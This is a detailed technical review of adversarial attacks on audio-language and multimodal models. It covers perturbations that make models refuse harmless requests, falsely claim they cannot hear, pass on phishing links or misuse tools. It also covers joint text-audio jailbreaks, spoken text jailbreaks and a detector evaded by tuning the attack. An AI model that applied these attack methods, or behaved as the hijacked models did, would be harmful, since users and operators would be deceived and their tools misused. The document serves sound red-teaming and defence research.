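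That comparison favours AudioHijack because its ratio doesn't count the echo as a change. The ratio measures the distance from a recording that already has the echo, while the other attack's ratio measures the distance from the original. The paper calls the result imperceptible based on automatic measures, without a listening test. A user who has never heard the original may well take the echo for that of an ordinary room, though a dry studio recording that suddenly sounds like a hall could attract attention.

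### Thirteen models and six kinds of misbehaviour

Chen and colleagues tried to make the models claim that they can't hear the audio, refuse a harmless request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link, take on a different persona, or misuse a tool. For the first five behaviours, they used ten target sentences and tested each on every model with 100 instructions not used in the optimisation, for a total of 13,000 trials. Each perturbed recording was 15 seconds long.

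Averaged over the models, the target sentence appeared in 89% to 95% of answers, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Three other language models judged that the behaviour itself occurred in 84% to 94% of answers. The rates differ because a model can write the target sentence and then retract it later in the same answer, as VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes did with false statements.

Only three of the models could use tools. For these, a success required the software to execute the call with the right details.

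| Unauthorised action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The ranges cover two ways of wording the target. The paper reports overall average success of 79% to 96% on unseen instructions, and the 79% is the average of the three models in the last row. Voxtral-Mini did worst there because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

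SpeechGPT was the exception, showing the intended behaviour in only 15% to 42% of trials, while the other models averaged more than 90%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its 1,000 audio codes, which give the attacker fewer combinations to search. Each code must also cover a wider range of sounds, so a perturbation may have to be larger to change the code. Kang and colleagues also found SpeechGPT the hardest to attack, but they suggest the reason was its extensive training on user conversations. Neither group tested its explanation, for instance by retraining one model with codebooks of different sizes.

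A short perturbation has less effect in a long recording. When the attack altered only 15 seconds of a clip, its success rate on the small model Gemma-3n fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89%. The computation took between 32 and 107 minutes on two graphics cards, but the attacker has to do it only once and doesn't need to know when or how someone will use the recording.

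### Tests on Microsoft's and Mistral's services

Chen and colleagues also sent recordings to three commercial voice agents, one on Microsoft's Azure platform and two from Mistral. They could not access the weights on the companies' servers, but both companies had openly released the weights of the same or closely related models. They made the recordings for Azure's Phi-4-Multimodal using a local copy of that model, and the recordings for both Mistral agents using a local copy of Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Small, the larger Mistral agent, uses the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model.

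| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For each misbehaviour, the researchers submitted 50 attacks that had already succeeded on the local model, so the rates for untested recordings would be lower. The first two columns are close to a white-box attack. Only the third is for a substantially different model, and its average success rate is 45%, compared with 72% for Voxtral-Mini. The success rate for phishing links falls most with the change of model, probably because one wrong character breaks a link, whereas a refusal can take many forms.

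The researchers called the models directly and supplied the tools themselves, rather than breaking into a finished product such as a phone assistant. They reported the problem to Mistral and Microsoft. According to the online magazine Futurism, relaying reporting by IEEE Spectrum, Mistral didn't respond to a request for comment. Microsoft replied that the study had tested direct interactions with the model, while in practice developers build models into applications and can add further protections, for which Microsoft offers tools and guidance.

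Microsoft describes the test accurately, and the Voxtral-Mini result suggests that one such layer, asking the user before an email is sent, would stop some attacks. But a confirmation step wouldn't prevent a false answer or a refusal, and Microsoft's reply leaves it to application developers to add such layers. Futurism, by contrast, makes the threat sound greater than the evidence supports. It describes sounds that no human ear can detect, hidden in a video playing in the background near a smart speaker. The experiments didn't include human listeners or playback through a loudspeaker.

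### What the defences caught

Chen and colleagues found no existing defence against this attack, so they adapted several from text models and speech recognisers. Two results in the table below use the area under the curve. This is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
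| Warn the model in its prompt and show it examples | Attack success falls by less than 7 points for most misbehaviours |
| Ask the model whether its answer fits the user's request | Catches 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings |
| Hide some audio tokens and see how much the output changes | Area under the curve 0.71–0.85 |
| Distort the recording and see how much the output changes (WaveGuard) | Area under the curve below 0.6 |
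| Compare attention to the recording with attention to the user's request | Catches 93% of attacks, and 98% of alarms are correct |
| The same, when the attacker knows about it | Catches 69% of attacks, and 90% of alarms are correct |

When the model reviewed its own answers, it missed almost all the refusals and claims that it couldn't hear the audio, which look like ordinary answers. It did better with openly malicious ones. WaveGuard's poor result may partly reflect how it was adapted for an audio-language model. It was designed to compare two transcripts from a speech recogniser, and a model that answers questions doesn't produce transcripts. None of the tests tried adding random noise, the defence that had stopped most of Peri and colleagues' jailbreaks.

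Monitoring the model's attention worked best because AudioHijack relies on drawing that attention to the recording. To evade the detector, the researchers lowered κ, which sets how much attention the attack must draw. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points, while the detector's miss rate rose from 7% to 31%. The researchers tried only this adjustment, and an attacker who optimised directly against the detector might do better.

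False alarms would also matter more in use than in the test. If half the test recordings were attacks, the first detector's figures imply false alarms on about 1.9% of harmless recordings. In a service where one recording in 1,000 is an attack, that means about 20 false alarms for every attack caught. The detector also needs the model's internal attention weights, so the company that runs the model would have to run the detector too.

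### Attacking the encoder alone

Many developers build on a published audio encoder, often Whisper's, and keep their language model private. An attacker can then compute gradients for the encoder but not for the rest of the system. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) asked whether the encoder's gradients are enough to attack the whole system.

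They synthesised a recording t of a target phrase and looked for a universal perturbation that makes any speech x resemble t inside the encoder. If f(x)_u is the encoder's vector for frame u, they minimised

average over frames of 1 − cos( f(x + δ)_u , f(t)_u )

over many recordings x. T-SemAttack, described earlier, uses the cosine to push speech away from the original, whereas this attack pulls it towards a chosen phrase. Leaving out the language model also made each optimisation step 3.7 times as fast and halved the memory needed.

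They built one perturbation per phrase from audiobook recordings and tested it on Qwen2-Audio with 1,000 new recordings from each of three collections.

| Target phrase | Telephone-style requests | Audiobooks | One-second commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% |
| "Unlock the door" | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| "I will delete your data" | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% |

Average success rates per phrase ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%, which is striking for a single perturbation added to speech it wasn't made for. Random noise of the same maximum strength never succeeded. Neekhara and colleagues' 2019 universal perturbation could only garble a transcript.

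Ziv and colleagues counted an attack as a success if Qwen2-Audio's transcription matched the target phrase, ignoring capitals, punctuation and a few spellings of "Qwen". They describe the tests as unauthorised activation, command injection and behavioural hijacking, but the model was not connected to a door lock and took no action. A model that transcribes "unlock the door" correctly might still ignore the command when the user has asked for a summary. AudioHijack tested whether a model would act on injected commands, but its attack used gradients from the whole model.

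The perturbation may also be easy to hear. It could reach 2% of full amplitude, which Ziv and colleagues call perceptually subtle based on spectrograms. If a quiet speaker averages 5% of full amplitude and the perturbation averages 1.5%, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 10 decibels, which makes the audio far noisier than the jailbreaks in *SpeechGuard*.

The experiment covers one language model, so it doesn't show that the same perturbation would work on another with the same encoder. The closest evidence comes from Voxtral-Small, which has the same encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model. Perturbations built on Voxtral-Mini kept part of their effect on Voxtral-Small, although the two language models come from the same company.

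### Making the model talk for longer

As with speech recognisers, an attacker can make the output expensive by delaying the end token. If p_t is the probability that the model stops at step t, having got that far, the expected length of the answer is

E = Σ t · p_t · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_{t−1}), summed over all steps t

If the probability p of stopping is the same at every step and there is no limit on the answer's length, the expected length E is 1/p. Lowering p from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000 makes the answer five times as long on average. The attack in *Never Stop Speaking* pushes E towards the maximum and also penalises the end token directly, most heavily at late steps, where the model would normally stop. It perturbs only the parts of the recording that contain speech, and a further term keeps the encoder's output close to its output for the original recording.

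The experiments capped output at 1,024 tokens and counted an attack as successful when the model reached that limit. The attack also worked on Qwen2-Audio in 83% of attempts and raised its average output from 187 to 913 tokens. Random noise never succeeded. Removing the direct penalty on the end token from the loss cut the success rate from 84% to 12%, while removing any other single part lowered it by at most five percentage points.

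The text of the answers stayed much the same, and the extra output was mostly silence between fragments of speech. A user would hear a normal answer with very long pauses, and the operator would pay for about five times as many tokens. The operator can limit this cost by capping the length of answers, and long runs of silence should be easy to detect.

The attack needs the model's weights. Perturbations made on one model succeeded on another in only 7% to 13% of attempts, and MP3 compression weakened them.

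## How can one altered channel mislead a model that also sees and reads?

When a model processes both the picture and the sound of a video, the picture can contradict an altered soundtrack. Whether this makes the model harder to mislead through sound alone depends on how it combines its inputs. Some models map every input into a shared vector space, others merge the outputs of several encoders, and many recent ones pass everything to a language model as a single sequence.

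### Moving a sound next to an unrelated text

ImageBind and AudioCLIP are sets of encoders that turn images, sounds and texts into vectors in a shared embedding space. Training pulls matching inputs together and pushes others apart, so a photograph of a dog and a recording of barking end up close to each other. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, used projected gradient descent to move an image or sound next to a text of their choice. They minimised

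1 − cos( f(x + δ), g(t) )

where f is the encoder for the altered input, g is the text encoder and t is the chosen text.

The attack can move an image much closer to a false label than ordinary images are to their true ones, because matching pairs in such a space are not very close. In ImageBind, the average cosine between an image and its correct label was 0.29, an angle of about 73 degrees. ImageBind usually picks the correct label only because the other labels are even further away. When each pixel could change by one step out of 255, the cosine between the altered image and a randomly chosen wrong label reached 0.57, and ImageBind picked that label for 93% of images. With 16 steps, the cosine was 0.96, or about 17 degrees, and the attack always worked.

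The table shows how often altered sounds matched the attacker's label or caption, out of 100 sounds in each test.

| Largest change to any input number | ImageBind, label | ImageBind, caption | AudioCLIP, label | AudioCLIP, caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 13% | 1% | 93% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 48% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The two models can't be compared row by row, because the attack changed waveform samples for AudioCLIP and mel spectrogram values for ImageBind. An outsider attacking ImageBind would still have to find a recording that produces the altered spectrogram. ImageBind's training included no pairs of sounds and texts, and it labelled only 23% of the unaltered sounds correctly. The altered sounds therefore matched their false labels far more reliably than the unaltered ones matched their true labels.

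An attacker who controls the embedding doesn't need to know which program will use it. Zhang and colleagues gave the embeddings of altered images to an image generator, and a classifier assigned 64% of the resulting pictures to the attacker's label and none to the original label. The same classifier still recognised 77% of the altered images themselves, compared with 85% before the attack, so the perturbation misled ImageBind but had little effect on an unrelated model. An attacker can even align an image with a kind of input that the program doesn't accept. For example, an accessibility app that describes photographs aloud takes no text, but an attacker could change its description of a photograph by aligning the photograph with any sentence.

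The evidence for transfer comes from images. Perturbations built on two versions of OpenCLIP, an open model that links images and text, misled ImageBind every time and a partly trained version of AudioCLIP 90% of the time. They did not transfer to the fully trained AudioCLIP. However, both ImageBind and AudioCLIP were built on versions of CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces.

Amazon's Titan embedding was a harder test because its internals were secret. Only 3% of the altered images worked on it directly. A search using repeated queries succeeded on 42% of 50 images when it started from the altered versions, compared with 30% when it did not. The combined attack used about 18,000 queries per image, which cost just over a dollar at Amazon's price at the time. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) reported in *Breaking the Illusion* that regenerating the input with a generative model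 reduced the attack's success on ImageBind to nearly zero.

### One bad input can outweigh two good ones

Other systems run a separate encoder on each channel and then merge, or fuse, the results. The simplest method is to average each answer's scores across the channels. Suppose a system has to decide whether someone in a kitchen is washing or cutting.

| Channel | Score for "wash" | Score for "cut" |
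|---|---|---|
| Picture | 5 | 1 |
| Motion | 4 | 2 |
| Altered sound | 0 | 15 |
| Average | 3 | 6 |

Two of the three channels favour "wash", but the average favours "cut". A majority vote would choose "wash" despite the sound, but averaging gives a channel more influence the larger its score is, and ordinary training doesn't limit how large an attacker can make that score.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested how much altering one channel harms a model that uses several. One task was to name the action in a kitchen video as a verb and a noun, using the picture, motion and sound. Another was to decide whether a filmed review was positive or negative, using the reviewer's face, voice and words. The main models joined the channels' features and passed them through further layers, which is more flexible than averaging.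 For comparison, the researchers trained models that never received the sound.

| Task | Accuracy, nothing altered | Accuracy, model without sound | Accuracy, sound altered | Sound altered, fusion trained to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (verb and noun) | 30.2% | 25.6% | 0.0% | 22.1% |
| Kitchen verbs | 59.0% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 46.5% |
| Film reviews | 79.8% | 78.6% | 56.9% | 73.2% |

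Removing the sound lowered the review model's accuracy by about one percentage point, while altering it lowered accuracy by 23 points, to not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A channel that contributes little to correct answers can therefore cause many errors when it is altered. Averaging the channels did not protect the kitchen model, whose action accuracy fell from 27.6% to 0.0%.

The attack changed the features computed from the sound, such as the spectrogram in the kitchen task, so these results are an upper estimate of what an attacker who can only supply a recording could achieve. Yang and colleagues also found the weakness in object detection for self-driving cars, even though the camera and two depth maps used there largely show the same objects. Altering one channel cut average precision for cars, a measure that combines missed objects and false detections, from 93.5% to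 between 1.6% and 14.3%, depending on the channel.

An attacker with a choice of channels will pick the weakest. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, derive a simple estimate of which one that is. If zₘ stands for the features of channel m inside the model, and the attacker may change them by a fixed fraction λ of their size, the loss rises by roughly

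λ · ‖∇L with respect to zₘ‖ · ‖zₘ‖

If the gradient for the sound has size 0.5 and its features have size 10, the product is 5. For a picture with a gradient of size 0.2 and features of size 20, the product is 4, so the sound is the better target. In the experiments, the same relative change caused clearly more damage in some channels than in others. However, these experiments changed features inside the model, not the recordings themselves.

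The other channels don't appear directly in the estimate's formula, so they protect the model only if it has learned to rely less on the altered channel, which makes the gradient smaller.

### An instruction that stays in the conversation

A chat model receives the conversation so far as part of its input. If x is a recording, q₁ and q₂ are the user's first two questions and a₁ is the model's first answer, the model draws its second answer from

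P(a₂ | x + δ, q₁, a₁, q₂)

The recording affects a₂ both directly and through a₁. In their 2023 study of indirect prompt injection, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the second route to steer a whole dialogue. They altered an image or a sound so that the model's first answer contained an instruction they had chosen. The instruction remained in the conversation as the model's own words, and the model followed it in later answers, although the user had only asked about the image or sound.

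This attack alters one input and leaves everything else the model receives unchanged, including the user's questions. Adding a correct picture or text later may not help, because the model reads it together with a history that already contains the attacker's instruction. PandaGPT, one of the models attacked, receives images and sounds through ImageBind, so a system of this kind can also inherit the weaknesses of a shared embedding.

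The study has too few cases to show how often the attack works. AudioHijack later tested the related method of forcing the opening of an answer in thousands of trials, but mostly looked at single answers. Single answers don't show how long an injected instruction lasts in a real conversation, where users change the subject or object to strange replies.

### Changing only the soundtrack of a video

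In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of sound-only attacks on models that also take video. They left the picture and the question unchanged and tried to get any wrong answer from the model. Their main target was VideoLLaMA2, in which an audio encoder and a visual encoder feed a 28-layer language model.

The researchers used one ten-second sound as a universal perturbation for all videos, repeating it when a video was longer. They started from a recording of bells and, with full access to the model, optimised the sound with six objectives, each aimed at a different stage of processing.

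1. Lower the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Turn the audio encoder's vectors away from those for the original sound, as measured by the cosine.
3. Reduce the language model's attention to the video.
4. Increase its attention to the sound.
5. Make its attention pattern random.
6. Turn the vectors in all its layers away from their original directions.

They trained the perturbations on AVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. They tested the perturbations on AVQA, Music-AVQA (questions about musical performances) and AVSD (written descriptions of home videos). The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. The last column gives a version of the signal-to-noise ratio that ignores changes in overall volume.

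| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the correct answer's probability | 10.27% | 10.74% | 50.43% | −11.48 dB |
| Turn the encoder's vectors | 89.12% | 12.92% | 57.03% | −1.77 dB |
| Reduce attention to video | 18.72% | 7.94% | 49.34% | −1.02 dB |
| Increase attention to sound | 56.21% | 9.81% | 43.85% | 0.33 dB |
| Make attention random | 17.24% | 9.81% | 45.67% | 0.05 dB |
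| Turn the vectors in all layers | 15.13% | 10.28% | 41.53% | 0.56 dB |
| All six together | 96.03% | 13.80% | 59.48% | −6.23 dB |

With all six objectives, VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVQA fell from 95.6% to 3.9%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the perturbation must push the model towards particular wrong answers, or towards text that matches none of the options. The model still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.85 per token, compared with 0.93 without the attack, so an operator could hardly detect the attack by looking for uncertainty.

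The attention scores suggest that the altered sound gained much more influence even though the model still attended to the video. The average score for the sound rose from 9.0 to 29.2, while the score for the video fell only from 15.5 to 13.3. The attack that only increased attention to sound worked best in the early layers, flipping 39.75% of answers when aimed at the first ten layers and 2.04% when aimed at the last ten.

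Hussain and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the audio encoder is the critical weak point. They reached it because attacking the encoder worked much better than attacking the answer's probability, which reached only 10.27% after 300,000 optimisation steps on 2,000 examples. But the same answer-probability objective reached 93.15% after 500,000 steps on 10,000 examples, and 64.07% after only 200,000 steps on 1,000 examples. Fewer steps on fewer examples should not work six times as well, so the 10.27% looks more like an unlucky run than the limit of the method. The researchers also found that results are sensitive to the starting point. The encoder attack does have a practical advantage, because it doesn't need correct answers to learn from.

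The perturbation's success depended heavily on the kind of sound it was trained on. One trained on Music-AVQA flipped 89.07% of the answers there but only 2.30% on AVQA, which suggests that other perturbations had low success rates on Music-AVQA because of their training data, not because questions about music are hard to attack. An attacker therefore has to know roughly what kind of video the sound will accompany.

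The AVSD results are harder to interpret. Another language model graded each description as correct or incorrect, and each of the seven attacks changed between 41% and 60% of the verdicts, including the attacks that did little on AVQA. The preprint doesn't report how often the verdicts changed when the researchers added ordinary noise, so part of the effect might have come from adding any loud sound.

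### Does the attack work on other models?

Perturbations built on VideoLLaMA2 flipped 4.61% of correct answers from Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.62% from Qwen 3 Omni, two newer omni-modal models. Hussain and colleagues take this as evidence of limited transfer, but they tested answers only with the objective that had flipped 10.27% on VideoLLaMA2 itself. Perturbations built directly on the Qwen models with the same objective flipped just 5.10% and 4.40%. The objective was weak even without transfer, so these results are little evidence of how well perturbations transfer.

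The encoder attack also had less effect on the Qwen models. It reduced the average cosine similarity between original and altered vectors to 0.50 in VideoLLaMA2's encoder, but only to 0.74 in Qwen 2.5 Omni's and 0.93 in Qwen 3 Omni's when optimised for those encoders. The headline figure of 96% therefore applies to VideoLLaMA2, a 2024 model. The Qwen models may resist better because of their Whisper-style encoders or their training, or the attack may only need more optimisation.

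### Is the perturbation quiet?

The preprint describes effective attacks as having low perceptual distortion, which it defines as a signal-to-noise ratio above 0 decibels and a score of at most 0.08 on the LPIPS measure. The signal-to-noise limit is very loose, because at 0 decibels the perturbation is as strong as the sound. The attacks on speech recognisers described earlier often stayed above 20 or 30 decibels.

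The two most successful attacks don't meet even this limit. The encoder attack, at −1.77 decibels, adds sound with 1.5 times the power of the original, and the combined attack, at −6.23 decibels, adds sound with about four times the power of the original. Of the attacks above 0 decibels, the best flipped 56.21% of the AVQA answers.

The LPIPS scores don't show whether the recordings sound alike either. LPIPS compares two images using the internal features of a network trained on pictures, and the researchers applied it to spectrograms. A low score means that the two spectrograms produce similar features in such a network, and nobody listened to the recordings to check how they sound. The attack budgets also give reason to doubt that they sound alike. The budgets ranged from 0.3 to 1.0 on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1, so even the smallest allowed changes of 30% of full amplitude.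 Raina and colleagues and Ziv and colleagues limited their perturbations to 2%.

A loud perturbation may still be useful to an attacker. Someone who posts a video can add any soundtrack, and bells or street noise would not seem strange in many videos. The results support a threat in which viewers hear the added sound but don't suspect its purpose, though they don't support the claim that the change is subtle.

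Loudness alone also doesn't explain why the attacks work, and the shape of the sound clearly matters too. The loudest perturbation, at −11.48 decibels, flipped the fewest answers on AVQA. The attack that reduced attention to video was almost as loud as the encoder attack but flipped 18.72% of answers, compared with 89.12% for the encoder attack. The encoder attack also raised Whisper's word error rate by 96 percentage points, while the louder combined attack raised it by 49, although the researchers say Whisper responds mainly to the size of the distortion.

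All the experiments in the preprint used files. In the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Hussain and colleagues added a fourth model and simulated how rooms change the sound, and they report that the perturbations remained effective. This makes it more plausible that the attack would work through a loudspeaker, but as the SpeechBrain attack showed, success in simulated rooms may not carry over to real ones.

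### Do the questions need the sound at all?

If most AVQA questions depended on the soundtrack, a loud perturbation could cause wrong answers just by drowning it out. Many of the questions are designed to require both sight and hearing. Replacing the soundtrack with silence and counting the correct answers would directly test this dependence, but the preprint doesn't include this test.

The loudest perturbation has 14 times the power of the original sound, so it should hide much of the information in that sound. VideoLLaMA2 still answered 85.0% of the AVQA questions correctly, compared with 95.6% without the perturbation. Some of the original sound may have remained recognisable, but the model evidently gets most answers from the picture and the wording of the question. Drowning out the soundtrack therefore can't explain a fall to 3.9%, and the successful attacks must have made the model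 disregard or misread a picture that was sufficient for most of the answers.

The kitchen and review experiments of Yang and colleagues lead to the same conclusion more cleanly, because they compare an altered channel with a missing one. In all these cases, the sound helped the model little, but altering it could still ruin the model's answers.

### Does a second channel protect a model or expose it?

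A second channel protects a model against the loss of the first. The loudest SoundBreak perturbation raised Whisper's word error rate by 97 percentage points, making its transcripts almost entirely wrong, but changed only about a tenth of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers on AVQA. The tasks differ, since a transcript depends on the sound and most AVQA answers don't, but being able to answer from the picture is the benefit of a second channel. A microphone fault or a noisy street would therefore do less harm to a model that can also see.

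An extra channel often gives an attacker who can optimise a perturbation another input to attack. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary fusion models with three inputs were not significantly better on the harder tasks than a model with one input under the same attack. Adding a microphone to a camera system for a few points of accuracy may also let an attacker who can't touch the camera control the result. Shared embeddings give the attacker more targets to choose from, because an image or a sound can be aimed at a target in any modality the embedding space covers.

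The last column of the table on fusion shows that this exposure can be avoided. That model had the same three inputs and the same encoders, but its fusion layers were trained to detect when one channel disagreed with the others and to leave it out. When an attacker who knew about this defence altered the sound, the model named 22.1% of kitchen actions correctly, close to the 25.6% for a model that never received the sound. The method needs at least two unaltered channels that agree. With only a picture and a soundtrack, a model may detect that they conflict but has no third source to show which is wrong.

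## What does testing one channel at a time miss?

Suppose a model reaches the right decision by a margin of 1.0, and an attacker can reduce this margin by at most 0.6 through the sound and 0.6 through the picture. If a tester alters only the sound or only the picture, the model still gives the right answer, with at least 0.4 to spare. An attacker who alters both can reduce the margin by 1.2, so the model fails even though it passed both tests.

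A model with n input channels has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of altered channels. A model that takes text, sound and pictures has seven, made up of three single channels, three pairs and the full set. Testing one channel at a time covers the three single channels but misses the pairs and the full set.

The example assumes that the two effects add together. In a real model they may overlap, if both channels disturb the same internal features, or cancel out, if they push the model towards different wrong answers. The combined effect may also be larger than the sum, as when the altered picture removes the evidence that would have corrected the altered sound. A tester has to alter both channels at once to find out.

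### Misleading words in the sound and on the screen

In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) tested such combinations by mixing a synthetic voice into a video's soundtrack, writing text over the picture, or doing both. The words named a randomly chosen wrong answer, and the attack succeeded if the model gave that answer. These are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the attack needs no gradients and anyone can hear the voice at the default volume.

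The table shows attack success rates on MMA-Bench, a set of questions about what can be seen or heard in videos. In the last two columns, the wrong answer in the voice differed from the one in the text.

| Model and type of question | Voice only | Text only | Both, same answer | Different answers: voice's | Different answers: text's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, visual | 24.3% | 50.3% | 83.1% | 20.5% | 57.6% |
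| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio | 34.9% | 46.2% | 83.4% | 21.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, visual | 2.4% | 5.8% | 9.3% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, audio | 6.2% | 10.2% | 19.9% | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, visual | 0.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, audio | 6.7% | 12.2% | 17.7% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, visual | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, audio | 1.7% | 2.6% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 3.7% |

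On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the voice and text attacks clearly reinforced each other. Together they succeeded on 83% of the visual questions. If they had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on 62%, and even if they had never succeeded on the same question, the total would have been only 75%. The pair must therefore have succeeded on some questions where neither attack worked alone, as in the example with the margin.

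The evidence that the two attacks reinforce each other is weaker for the Gemini models. On Gemini 3.7 Flash's audio questions, the attacks would have succeeded 18% of the time if they worked independently, which is about as often as they succeeded together. On its visual questions, adding the voice to the text did not increase the success rate.

Attacks in which voice and text contradict each other are poor at producing one chosen answer, but they can be just as effective at causing errors as attacks in which the two agree. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on visual questions fell by 60 percentage points when voice and text agreed and by 56 when they disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on audio questions fell by 5.2 points when they agreed and by 8.4 when they disagreed. A tester who counts only targeted successes would rank the two attacks on Gemini almost equally.

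The low Gemini rates also depend on the benchmark. On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, the voice stated one of the wrong options. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave that answer 43.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% without the voice. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 10.0% to 32.2%.

In another test, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had to choose a robot's next task from two camera images and a spoken instruction, though no robot carried out the tasks. It chose correctly in 90% of 200 trials, and adding a harmless sentence made no difference. Adding a voice that named a different task, while keeping the real instruction, made the model choose that task in 25% of trials. When one camera image also contained matching text, the rate rose to 70%. The test didn't try misleading text alone, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from combining the two.

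### Optimising text and sound together

A user who wants a jailbreak controls both the written prompt and the recording. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, combined the standard white-box method for each. Greedy coordinate gradient searches for a suffix s to the written request, and projected gradient descent alters an accompanying recording x. Both lower the same loss:

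(1/Q) Σ L(yᵢ | qᵢ, s, x + δ), summed over i from 1 to Q

Here the qᵢ are harmful requests and the yᵢ are answers that begin by agreeing to them. Each round takes a gradient step on the sound, then updates the suffix with the new sound as the audio input.

They optimised one suffix and one perturbation on eight requests and tested the pair on 480 others, so the attack is universal. The targets were Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio, Gemma 3n and Qwen2.5-Omni. They classified the answers as safe or harmful with Llama Guard 3, a text classification model.

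According to the paper, the joint attack succeeded between 1.5 and 20 times as often as attacks on one channel. These ratios depend heavily on the single-channel success rate, and a factor of 20 is possible only if that rate is 5% or less. On Qwen2-Audio, a 16-token suffix alone succeeded on 90.9% of requests, so a joint attack could succeed at most 1.1 times as often. On Qwen2.5-Omni, a 16-token suffix alone succeeded on 59% of requests and the best joint setting on 79%, a factor of 1.3.

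On Gemma 3n, even a suffix four times as long succeeded on only 3.0% of requests, and altering the sound alone had little effect. Combining a suffix with altered sound did produce jailbreaks, especially when the recording was several seconds of music. Testing one channel at a time would therefore have made Gemma 3n look robust. The researchers note in an appendix that combining the two helped most where each was weak on its own.

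The text-only baseline had no recording, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the perturbation from the effect of adding any sound. The distinction may matter because, in early trials described in the same appendix, plain random noise made handwritten text jailbreaks more successful on Qwen2-Audio, and longer noise worked better. The noise had no effect on Gemini.

The attacker can optimise the two channels one after the other. Krishnan and colleagues also tested this by optimising the suffix without any sound, then holding it fixed while they altered the recording. This took between a quarter and a sixth of the computing time of joint optimisation. Its success rate was about 10 percentage points lower on average, but the gap narrowed with longer suffixes, and in some settings with Gemma 3n the sequential attack did better. A tester with a collection of text jailbreaks could therefore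 check for joint failures with fairly little computing time by adding an optimised recording to each.

### Text jailbreaks that still work when spoken

Attackers have practiced far more with text than with sound. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether attackers can have a synthetic voice read a text jailbreak aloud. They used three methods that reword a harmful request: PAP, which uses persuasion; AutoDAN-Turbo, which searches for effective strategies; and ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and embeds it in another task. They tried 100 requests on five omni-modal and audio-language models, without using gradients.

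StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how specifically and convincingly it complied. The figures are averages of these scores, not success rates.

| Attack | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Four attacks designed for audio scored between 0.23 and 0.62, so only spoken PAP clearly beat the best of them. None of the four used gradients to alter the waveform.

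The paper explains the carry-over through the model's internal vectors. Developers train omni-modal models to represent a sentence in the same way whether it arrives as text or as speech. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of vectors, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Then the probabilities of an unsafe answer satisfy

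|P(unsafe, spoken) − P(unsafe, written)| ≤ √(D/2)

If D is 0.02, the probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so a jailbreak that works 84% of the time in writing must work at least 74% of the time when spoken. If D is 2 or more, the bound is at least 1, so it doesn't limit the difference. The table compares the bound with the measured scores, using the paper's estimates of D for the last layer.

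| Model | Attack | Estimated D | Largest difference allowed | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
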